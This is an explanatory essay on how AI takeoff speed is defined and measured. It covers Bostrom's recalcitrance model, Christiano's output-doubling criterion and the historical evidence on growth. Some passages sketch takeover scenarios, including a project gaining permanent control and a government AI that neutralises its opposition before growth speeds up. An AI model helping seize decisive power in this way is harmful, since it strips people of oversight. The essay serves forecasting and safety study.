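# How AI takeoff speed is defined and measured

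## What a definition of takeoff speed must specify

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. Some writers instead use the term for the period in which AI's effects on the world grow from modest to overwhelming. Takeoff speed is how quickly the transition happens. Forecasters, AI companies and policy researchers argue about it because it affects how long people would have to notice problems and respond. They often call a takeoff "fast" or "slow" without saying where it starts, where it ends or what they expect to increase in between, so two people who expect the same events can disagree about whether the takeoff will be fast.

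### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the core argument in 1965, in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He gave no figure in the passage for how long the explosion would take. The phrase is still in use. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported in September that some leading figures in AI think the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion.

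Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did mention durations. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" and thought existing models of the future would stop working after it. He expected the new minds to create still more intelligent ones at shorter and shorter intervals. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards.

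Twelve years later, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, distinguished a "soft takeoff" from a "hard takeoff". A soft takeoff takes years, and people might dispute even when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. This definition of a hard takeoff combines speed with lack of warning, though a takeoff could have one without the other. By 2008 the two terms were familiar enough that Templeton (2008), in *Better word than "singularity"*, proposed replacing "singularity" with "the takeoff", partly because students of the subject already talked that way.

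Writers have used "fast" and "slow" in different senses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorted takeoffs by calendar time. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. People who followed Christiano came to use "slow" for something close to "smooth", and a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than an abrupt one, since AI helps to build better AI throughout. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that its writer had long assumed "slow" meant "takes longer" and expected policymakers to make the same mistake.

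### Takeoff speed and timelines

AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines an "AI timeline" as an expectation about how much time will pass before important AI events, especially the arrival of human-level AI. Takeoff speed instead concerns the time between two such events. Vinge gave a timeline, the window from 2005 to 2030, and also guessed that takeoff would take a month or two.

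A commenter under the LessWrong post gave an example of a long timeline with a short takeoff. Suppose AI improves only because developers use more computation, that the first AI able to transform the economy needs a training run of 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations, and that superintelligence needs one of 10<sup>34</sup>. Both numbers are enormous, so the wait for either could be long. But the second is only about three times the first, so developers who reach the first milestone might reach the second about a year later.

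When takeoff starts and how fast it goes may be correlated, though people disagree about the direction. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement from OpenAI, set out the two in a two-by-two matrix. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) Many at the company thought the safest quadrant was short timelines with a slow takeoff, partly because an early start leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that a newly capable system could use at once. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, by Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests the opposite correlation, with people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expecting a longer wait before it starts. One plausible reason is that whatever makes the later steps hard makes the earlier ones hard too. Both effects could be real, but the date takeoff starts would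 still be a different quantity from how long it lasts.

### Why AI progress might speed itself up

AI research is intellectual work that involves thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. An AI that does some of this work helps its developers finish the next AI sooner, and the next one can do more of the work. Whether this loop becomes an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly AIs get better at research compared with how quickly the research problems get harder.

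Suppose AI's research ability first takes 12 months to double, and each doubling halves the time the next one needs. The doublings then take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and their total never passes 24 months. If each doubling also makes the next one twice as hard to achieve, the two effects cancel, so every doubling takes 12 months and progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

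Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks AI is already accelerating its own development but stresses the limits on how much it can do so. Progress depends on computing power, data and research work, and AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. Researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, and all experiments draw on the same limited supply of chips. Linch points out that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. Others, including the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion at all.

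Much of the disagreement concerns two kinds of progress. Software progress means better algorithms and training data, which let developers get a more capable AI out of the chips they already own. Hardware progress means more computation, which comes from better chips, more of them, and the buildings and electricity to run them. Software can improve quickly because nobody has to build a factory first, but developers usually have to train a model before they benefit from a better training method. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, added this training step to its forecasting model in August 2026 and found that very fast takeoffs became less likely.

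Hardware has its own feedback loops. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes two of them alongside faster AI research. In one, revenue from AI pays for more data centres. In the other, robots run the mines, trucks and factories needed to build more robots, and eventually more chip plants.

Cotra distinguishes the "fast" and "slow" views by which feedback loops a takeoff needs. On the fast view, the software loop is enough. Once AI fully automates AI research, vastly superhuman AI follows within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the loop must also include the physical work of making chips and everything upstream of them. Takeoff is then more gradual, and people would see signs of it in the physical world before AI could fully automate science. Even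 this "slow" takeoff goes from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years. Cotra suspects that many people who are unworried about AI expect neither kind of takeoff.

Hardware can speed up takeoff as well as slow it. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out AI's contribution to hardware research. Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, thinks that including this contribution would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

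### The six choices

A number for takeoff speed is meaningless until its author has settled six things: where the takeoff starts, where it ends, what quantity is rising, how time is measured, whose AI counts, and what condition the number depends on. Authors often make some of these choices without stating them.

Leaving out the starting point of takeoff causes the most confusion. One option is the "Automated Coder" of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which marks the full automation of coding. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, starts from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the takeoff has started" without giving a threshold that readers could check. In July 2026 he went further and said that the singularity had arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026),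 in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, put this claim to an analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed because AI was not yet setting its own goals or able to sustain itself. Altman and Jackson could have agreed on every fact about the models and still disagreed about whether the singularity had arrived.

The same takeoff can count as slow or fast depending on the starting point. Suppose AI fully automates coding in January 2028, matches the best human experts at everything in January 2033, and is far beyond them by July 2033. A forecaster who starts counting at automated coding reports a takeoff of five and a half years, while one who starts at expert-level AI reports six months. If both call anything over a year slow, the first reports a slow takeoff and the second a fast one. People also rarely agree on the cut-off between slow and fast. A commenter under the LessWrong post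 observed that one person's "slow" means more than ten years and another's means more than six months.

Cotra adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a mild version of it in mind. That puts the start of takeoff earlier, so the takeoff they expect looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

End points vary just as much, even when they share a name. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030, which the essay's opening describes as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The AI Futures Project calls a nearly identical milestone AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Patel's apparent end point is therefore where a takeoff from AGI to superintelligence would only be starting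 under the group's definitions. Cotra raises a more basic objection, that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming feats it should be able to perform.

A definition must also specify which quantity it tracks, such as the ability of AI systems, the share of tasks they can do, or the world's economic output. Cotra prefers progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, because it better conveys what people outside AI companies would experience. In her fast scenario, physical technology hardly changes at first and then leaps. She notes that a curve of AI systems' cognitive abilities in the same scenario would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Someone tracking cognitive abilities would therefore date the start of that takeoff earlier than someone tracking physical technology.

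Most definitions measure takeoff speed in calendar time, but other measures are possible. Cotra counts how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. Another commenter under the LessWrong post distinguished speed "by the stars" from speed relative to people. People may speed up too, because they can learn from AI systems and use them as tools. Calendar time is the measure that matters to them if they cannot keep up, but if they keep up well enough, even a takeoff that is very fast in calendar time could leave them only a little further behind.

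A definition must also specify whose AI counts. The date a threshold is crossed can vary widely depending on whether it applies to the leading company, any company, or the AI in general use around the world. When the AI Futures Project estimates how much AI speeds up software research, it gives separate figures for publicly available models and for those that companies keep internal. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, and much of their disagreement was over whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. Some definitions answer that question implicitly. The LessWrong wiki entry *AI takeoff* defines a "hard takeoff" as fast, abrupt and local, which leaves no term for a takeoff that is equally fast but spread across many companies.

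Finally, a definition must specify whether a forecast is of what will happen, including any laws, pauses or wars that slow AI down, or of what would happen if nobody slowed it down. Davidson's estimate that superintelligence would follow AGI in under a year is of the second kind, since it applies only if humanity does not choose to go slower.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project had not been very clear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. The group's supplementary materials had implied that they did, but in practice the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that from then on their forecasts would describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they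 consider more informative than guessing at the likelihood of various slowdowns.

The change makes the newer forecasts easier to interpret but harder to compare with the older ones, because some of the difference between them may come from the condition. The wording has since changed slightly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in its November forecasts. Read literally, that allows for accidental delays, such as a shortage of chips or money, which "as fast as is technically feasible" might rule out. Under either wording, a late arrival of superintelligence would not count against the forecast if governments had imposed a long pause.

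## Calendar time from human-level AI to superintelligence

The simplest way to measure a takeoff is to count the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) asked how long that would be, and defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. In 2014, Bostrom asked the question more precisely and set a much higher end point.

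### Bostrom's start and end points

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom graphs how the general intellectual ability of the most advanced AI system might rise over time. Takeoff starts when the curve reaches the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technology available in developed countries. Bostrom fixes this baseline at its 2014 level, so later gains in human ability do not raise it. The "civilization baseline" is higher and represents the combined intellectual ability of all humanity at the same date. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly greater than that combined ability.

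During takeoff the system may also pass the "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom thinks explosive growth is especially likely just after this point.

An AI could be much better than the best humans at virtually every task without outthinking all of humanity together. Most recent forecasters stop counting at that lower level, so they will report a shorter takeoff than Bostrom would for the same events. The graph also doesn't define what counts as one system. Suppose a company builds an AI as able as one adult and then runs a million copies of it. Bostrom points out that anyone who has human-level software can increase its collective intelligence just by adding computers. If all the copies together count as the system, the company could get through part of the takeoff this way.

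### The three bands

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He describes each speed by what people would have time to do.

A slow takeoff would let governments try one policy, see how it worked and then try another. Universities could train new experts, people who were losing out could organise campaigns, and countries could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom thinks most preparations made before a slow takeoff would become obsolete because better solutions would gradually become visible.

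In a moderate takeoff, people could apply existing political systems, surveillance regimes and network security protocols to the new problem, but they would not have time to develop new ones. A small group might manage to keep the takeoff secret. A fast takeoff could be over before anyone noticed anything unusual. At the slower end of the fast range, someone might still take a simple, pre-planned action, which Bostrom compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase", but otherwise the outcome would depend on earlier preparations.

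Bostrom also uses the bands to judge whether rival projects would take off at the same time. He estimated that the nearest follower trailed the leader by 1 to 60 months in six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher. Those gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so a fast takeoff would probably finish before a second project started its own, while slow takeoffs would probably overlap.

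In a moderate takeoff, whether the leading project can gain permanent control depends on more than the takeoff's total length. In one of Bostrom's examples, two projects each need a year to get from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months ahead. Each takes nine months to reach the crossover and three months to do the rest. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, which might be enough of a lead to gain permanent control.

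The boundaries of Bostrom's bands are imprecise. His first definitions leave out takeoffs that last weeks, but in the next chapter he counts a takeoff of weeks as fast and one of "many years" as slow. Other writers set different boundaries. The wiki entry *AI takeoff* allows a "hard takeoff" to last minutes, days or months, so a three-month takeoff is hard by that definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

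A bigger problem is the width of the moderate band. It runs from about one month to nearly ten years, a range of roughly a hundredfold, and most of today's disputed forecasts fall inside it. A forecast of seven years and Davidson's estimate of under a year both count as moderate. Bostrom's account of what institutions could do doesn't fit the whole band either. Institutions could pass a law, find out that it doesn't work and amend it in seven years, but usually not in two months. The bands distinguish a takeoff over a weekend from one over several generations, but few current disputes are about that difference.

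### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom analyses the speed of takeoff with a simple relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. It can come from the AI itself, its developers and the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. The AI reaches the crossover when it contributes more optimization power than everyone else combined.

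In the easiest case to calculate, recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, and all the effort comes from the AI, which devotes its whole intelligence, *I*, to improving itself. Optimization power then equals *I*, so d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially as *I* = *I*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*t*/*k*</sup>.

Suppose the AI starts at *I* = 1 and *k* is one year. At first it gains one unit of intelligence a year, and when it reaches 2 it is gaining two units a year. Its intelligence doubles about every eight months, reaching 148 after five years and 1,000 after 6.9 years. If optimization power had stayed at its starting level, the AI would have reached only 6 after five years.

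That would be a moderate takeoff, if we take a thousandfold gain as the end point. But if *k* were ten years, the same gain would take 69 years, and if *k* were one day, it would take a week. Growth is exponential in all these cases, so knowing that AI will improve itself exponentially is not enough to predict whether takeoff will be slow or fast. That depends on future recalcitrance, which nobody knows.

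Bostrom calls the relation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. He suggests one could calculate a system's recalcitrance from the effort applied and the resulting improvement. But the relation then holds by definition, so recalcitrance can't be used to predict future improvement unless there is some reason to think it will stay the same or change in a known way.

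He did give reasons to expect it to be low around human level. Spare computing power and a large stock of unread text might be available. An AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. The stock of unread text now looks less important, because developers train language models on much of the internet's text long before the models match people at everything.

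Takeoff can be much faster if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. In another of Bostrom's illustrations, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's ability, and outside effort alone doubles that ability every 18 months. Once the system reaches the crossover, its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and it becomes a thousand times as capable in just under 18 months. Bostrom concluded that a slow takeoff was improbable but possible.

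### Where "human-level" begins

Bostrom draws the human baseline as a single line, though he concedes in an endnote that a system might not reach it at a sharply defined moment. This would matter little if AI passed quickly through the whole range of human ability, and Bostrom thinks it may. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that people exaggerate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein because they treat them as the two ends of the intelligence scale. On a scale that included all possible minds, the two would be almost indistinguishable, and an AI might get from one to the other in a month or so.

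AI has taken much longer than that to cross the human range in some individual skills. In chess, it took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). In Go, it took more than 30 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Progress was faster in image classification, where AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

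Even within one skill, the measured length of a takeoff can depend heavily on the starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to overwhelming a world champion. The takeoff of computer Go lasted six months or more than thirty years, depending on whether "human-level" means the level of a professional or a beginner.

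Chess and Go are narrow skills, and for decades their programmers had only slow computers, so I don't expect general AI to follow the same schedule.

Recent progress has been quicker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems passing human expert baselines between 2023 and 2026 on a growing set of well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions. But AI can move through the human range quickly in every skill and still do so years later in some skills than in others.

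This unevenness, which researchers often call jaggedness, makes "human-level" ambiguous. Grace (2015) pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that by the time an AI has every human skill, it will be far past human level in many of them. AI Impacts (2014) considers a looser standard, which an AI meets if it is competitive with a person overall, even if it lacks some skills and is superhuman at others. That standard is hard to define, since companies already pay more for some machines, such as microscopes, than for a worker. Cost also matters, because an AI that could do everything a person can, but for ten billion dollars a year, would not replace many workers.

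To see how much the starting point can matter, suppose intellectual work requires only five skills. AI matches people at coding in year 0, mathematics in year 1, writing in year 2, managing long projects in year 6 and learning unfamiliar jobs in year 8. It becomes as cheap as a human worker in year 9 and reaches strong superintelligence in year 10.

| Starting point | Year reached | Length of takeoff |
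|---|---|---|
| AI matches people at most skills | 2 | 8 years |
| AI matches people at every skill, at any cost | 8 | 2 years |
| AI matches people at every skill, at human cost | 9 | 1 year |

Under the "every skill" standard, an obstacle to AI progress can make takeoff look faster. If AI mastered the last human skill only a month before reaching superintelligence, takeoff would last only a month. AI might even surpass humanity's combined ability overall while still lacking some minor human skill, in which case it would reach superintelligence before it counted as human-level.

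People are already applying these different standards to existing AI. In a February 2026 *Nature* article, described by Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks define general intelligence by breadth and depth, without requiring perfection or universality, and conclude that human-level machine intelligence has arrived. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, required AI to be more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* discusses a standard that no individual human meets, because it requires the abilities of a large collection of top experts.

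Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, expects that AI could meet different definitions of AGI at widely separated times because of its jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks. The choice of definition can already determine whether a fast takeoff is still possible. If AI reached the human baseline by February 2026, takeoff has lasted about ten months without producing strong superintelligence, which rules out a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition. If takeoff starts only when AI matches people at every task, it may not have started yet and could still be fast.

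### Counting work instead of months

Calendar time may be the wrong measure even if researchers agree on the start and end points. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a 2019 post that came out of discussions at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute summer programme, argues that the length of a takeoff matters because it affects how much people can do to influence the outcome. People may need less time if they can do more each day. The post therefore proposes measuring how much useful work humanity could do on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) between human-level AI and superintelligence.

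In the post's most extreme example, developers reach human-level AI by simulating people in virtual environments, and the simulated people keep their good intentions towards the rest of humanity. Civilisation would in effect run faster, so people might stay in control even if superintelligence arrived a few days later. In a less exotic example, AI automates most programming and makes code easier to reuse, so every computer scientist becomes 100 times as effective.

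If that multiplier applied to alignment research, a six-month takeoff would allow as much work as 50 years at the old pace. That is ten times as much as researchers would get done in a five-year takeoff without the speed-up.

The same tools would presumably help the people making AI more capable. If alignment and capabilities research both went 100 times faster, a takeoff that would have taken five years would take 18 days, with the same amount of alignment research completed. It would be just as long by the post's measure. But legislators and treaty negotiators would have only 18 days to respond, and they would be unlikely to work 100 times faster too. Calendar time is therefore still a reasonable measure for the political responses Bostrom had in mind, while the work-based measure is better suited to technical research. Tobias Baumann, another writer on takeoff, has also proposed economic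 and political clocks.

The main difficulty is measuring the work. The post offers two measures, which it calls "anecdotal": the economic output that humans produce during takeoff, and the number of AI safety papers published in that time. Neither is very good. Most economic output has nothing to do with alignment, and the human part of it could shrink just as AI made alignment research much more productive. Paper counts would rise if AI made papers easier to write, whether or not the papers were useful.

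A commenter on the post argued that it is hard to predict how much work people would do in a crisis, because their effectiveness can change greatly, as industrial output did during the Second World War. The commenter added that nobody knows how much work alignment requires, so even a perfect count of the work done would not show whether it was enough. For these reasons, the commenter still wanted more calendar time.

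*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates how time might be measured by how much work gets done. Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have an AGI-level system, because they can study the system and use it in their research. He supposes that progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that, so a month soon after AGI produces much more safety progress than a month several years later.

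In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test the system each time their work has cut its probability of causing a catastrophe by another 20%, for example from 50% to 40% and then to 32%. They may run several tests in a productive month and none in a year of little progress. Bostrom chooses the starting probabilities and how quickly they fall, but to follow this schedule, real developers would have to find out when the risk had fallen by 20%.

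## Whether world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one

Takeoff speed can be defined by economic growth, which avoids having to decide when AI becomes human-level. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. World output here means the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year.

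Christiano used output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He argued that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have AI that is merely very powerful. The weaker AI might raise growth to 50% a year, and he thought growth would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to rise from there to 100%. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already made strange, and people would probably be alarmed.

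### What the criterion measures

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a year grows by 100%. For the eight-year and two-year doublings, the rates are about 9% and 41%. World output currently grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Even in a slow takeoff, output would therefore grow about six times as fast as it does today.

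The criterion measures how abruptly growth speeds up, not how long the takeoff lasts. Two sequences of doublings can both take 31 years and still be classified differently. If output doubles in 16 years, then in 8, 4, 2 and 1, the takeoff is slow because the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. If output doubles in 25 years, then in 5, then in 1, the takeoff is fast because output grows by only 74% in the four years before the one-year doubling.

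Whether a takeoff counts as slow also depends on AI timelines. If a one-year doubling starts in January 2031, takeoff can be slow only if growth averages 19% a year from January 2027 until then. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who thought superintelligence was only a few years away, expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition because weaker AI systems would not have long enough to spread through the economy and double it.

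### Overlapping intervals and missing doublings

Christiano's wording doesn't make it entirely clear whether the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts. If the two can overlap, almost any takeoff counts as slow. Suppose output grows at 3% a year until the end of 2034 and then doubles during 2035. Because output also grew in the three years before 2035, it completes a four-year doubling late in 2035, shortly before it completes the one-year doubling.

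AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) closes this loophole by requiring the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins, and the calculations below do the same. Forecasters can still run into the problem because the only criterion in Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) is which doubling finishes first.

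Output might also never double in a year. AI progress could stall, governments could restrict AI, or growth could level off at 10% a year. If output never doubles in four years either, there is no takeoff in Christiano's sense, so someone who thinks a slow takeoff is unlikely doesn't have to expect a fast one. If growth levels off at 20%, output doubles in four years but never in one. It seems natural to call that slow, though the definition doesn't quite cover it because no one-year doubling follows.

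This third outcome matters when reading forecasts. WilliamKiely (2020) asked on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, whether a four-year doubling would happen before 2050. In October 2025 the forecast was 43%, while the forecast for Christiano's four-year doubling coming first was 57%. Both can't be correct probabilities for the same period, because a four-year doubling can't come first unless it happens. Either the 57% excludes futures with no takeoff or covers years after 2050, or the two groups of forecasters disagreed.

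### Adding AI output to human output

AI can improve steadily and still produce a fast takeoff by this criterion. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it may have little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers:

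World output = human output + AI output

Let human output stay at 1, and let AI output, *A*, grow *g*-fold each year. World output is now 1 + *A* and will be 1 + *gA* in a year's time. It doubles over that year if 1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), so the first one-year doubling starts when

*A* = 1/(*g* − 2)

If AI output at most doubles each year, world output never doubles in a year, because human output grows more slowly and always lowers the total growth rate a little.

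To find out whether takeoff is slow, we need to know how much output grew over the four years before the one-year doubling started. AI output was *A*/*g*<sup>4</sup> at the beginning of those four years, so world output has grown by a factor of

(1 + *A*) / (1 + *A*/*g*<sup>4</sup>)

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
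|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.85-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1.98-fold | On the boundary |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.50-fold | Fast |

If AI output triples each year, it goes from about 1% of human output to 100% of it in four years. World output falls just short of doubling in that time if human output stays constant. If human output grows by 3% a year, world output rises 2.19-fold and takeoff is slow. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is then at about 3.2-fold growth in AI output a year.

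In this model, AI output grows by the same factor every year, even in the fourfold case, which counts as fast. A fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion is therefore not evidence of a sudden breakthrough.

When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought AI output was already more than tripling each year. If the model were complete and that growth continued, takeoff would be fast. But the model leaves out several things that he expected to slow takeoff. The most important may be complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone.

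The way human and AI work combine can have a large effect. Suppose that world output is (√human work + √AI work)<sup>2</sup>, which is always more than the simple sum when both are present. If AI work grows fourfold a year, world output rises 2.67-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. In the additive model, output rises only 1.50-fold over those four years, so the takeoff is fast. With the square-root formula, AI work would have to grow about 5.6-fold a year for the takeoff to be fast.

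Even modest complementarity can therefore change whether takeoff counts as slow, and nobody knows how much there will be. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that one source of it, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would be enough by itself to make takeoff clearly slow. A commenter thought complementarity would be low enough to ignore.

Christiano also expected capital to grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. Twice as many researchers don't produce twice as much research if they share the same computers or get in each other's way. AI output has also been growing partly because investment has been growing, and that growth in investment becomes harder to sustain once companies are already spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

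Other considerations point towards a faster takeoff. A small minority of people work on AI research, but companies might assign half of all AI workers to it. AI progress could then speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Each extra AI worker might also become more valuable as the systems improved.

Christiano gave a 40–50% chance of a fast takeoff by his own criterion, up from 30%. Almost all of that probability was on takeoffs close to the boundary, which would count as slow if growth were slightly more gradual. So a forecaster who moves from 30% to 45% on this question may have changed their mind very little about what will happen.

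### Historical precedents

The AI Impacts researchers checked whether world output had ever sped up as abruptly as it would in a fast takeoff. They took estimates of output since prehistory from Wikipedia, which drew mostly on a dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, they calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that had taken no more than four times as long. If there was none, the acceleration was a precedent for a fast takeoff, although output was growing much more slowly than it would in one.

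There are two apparent cases of world output doubling in one period without first having doubled in a period four times as long. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of agriculture, and had probably never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years.

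The 300 years after 1300 nearly qualified as another exception. Output doubled in that period but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before it. However, output had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the later doubling did not qualify. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the fast growth afterwards may have been recovery. The Industrial Revolution is not among the exceptions, which makes it a slow takeoff by this measure.

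The evidence for the two exceptions is weak. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, DeLong built his long-run series from population estimates and crude estimates of income per person. Hanson has questioned the population figures from before 10,000 BC, which the older case depends on. The researchers also had to extrapolate the doubling time for that case. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, and at that rate the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken 45,000 years.

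Christiano had described his threshold as roughly strict enough to rule out any plausible historical precedent. After someone pointed him to the AI Impacts findings, he accepted that this was wrong, although he suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look less sharp. He then compared a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. If the estimates are right, a fourfold drop in doubling time is rare but possible, though they can't show whether AI will cause one.

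### Whether growth would come too late

Kokotajlo, the corresponding author on the AI Impacts study, later argued that world output is a poor measure of takeoff speed. His main argument is that AI can speed up the whole economy only after companies have designed new products, tested them, built factories and displaced established competitors. An AI, or a group of people using one, might gain lasting political or military power sooner.

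He therefore thinks that what he calls the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, will probably come before growth visibly accelerates. For example, an AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace most workers, but a political faction might find it worth the money. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it contributed little to growth.

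Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which the growth criterion is misleading. In one, new technologies take several years to spread. AI improves visibly, weaker systems become very profitable, and people learn about the dangers from smaller failures. But by the time companies have deployed enough robots and self-driving cars to affect world output, far more advanced technology exists, and annual growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30% in between. Takeoff is fast by Christiano's criterion even though people had years of warning.

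In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opposition. But it is too expensive to transform the economy straight away, and it needs time to acquire more computing power and get around the restrictions on it. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so takeoff is slow by the criterion, even though the decisive events are over before growth speeds up.

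These scenarios show that the measure could fail, but not how likely that is. Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a historical parallel. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but he dates the clear acceleration in world output to around 1850.

A commenter replied that growth in the leading countries had sped up earlier. Britain's population, a rough guide to its output at the time, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. World growth in the later period was 0.18% a year. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. Someone worried about missing an AI takeoff could apply Christiano's criterion to the leading AI countries, where growth would presumably speed up first.

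Christiano's more direct reply to the argument about delays is that he expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy one generation of AI widely, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better generation arrived. The disagreement is therefore about whether it takes longer to spread a new AI system through the economy or to build its successor. If AI research accelerates more than deployment does, Kokotajlo's concern becomes more serious.

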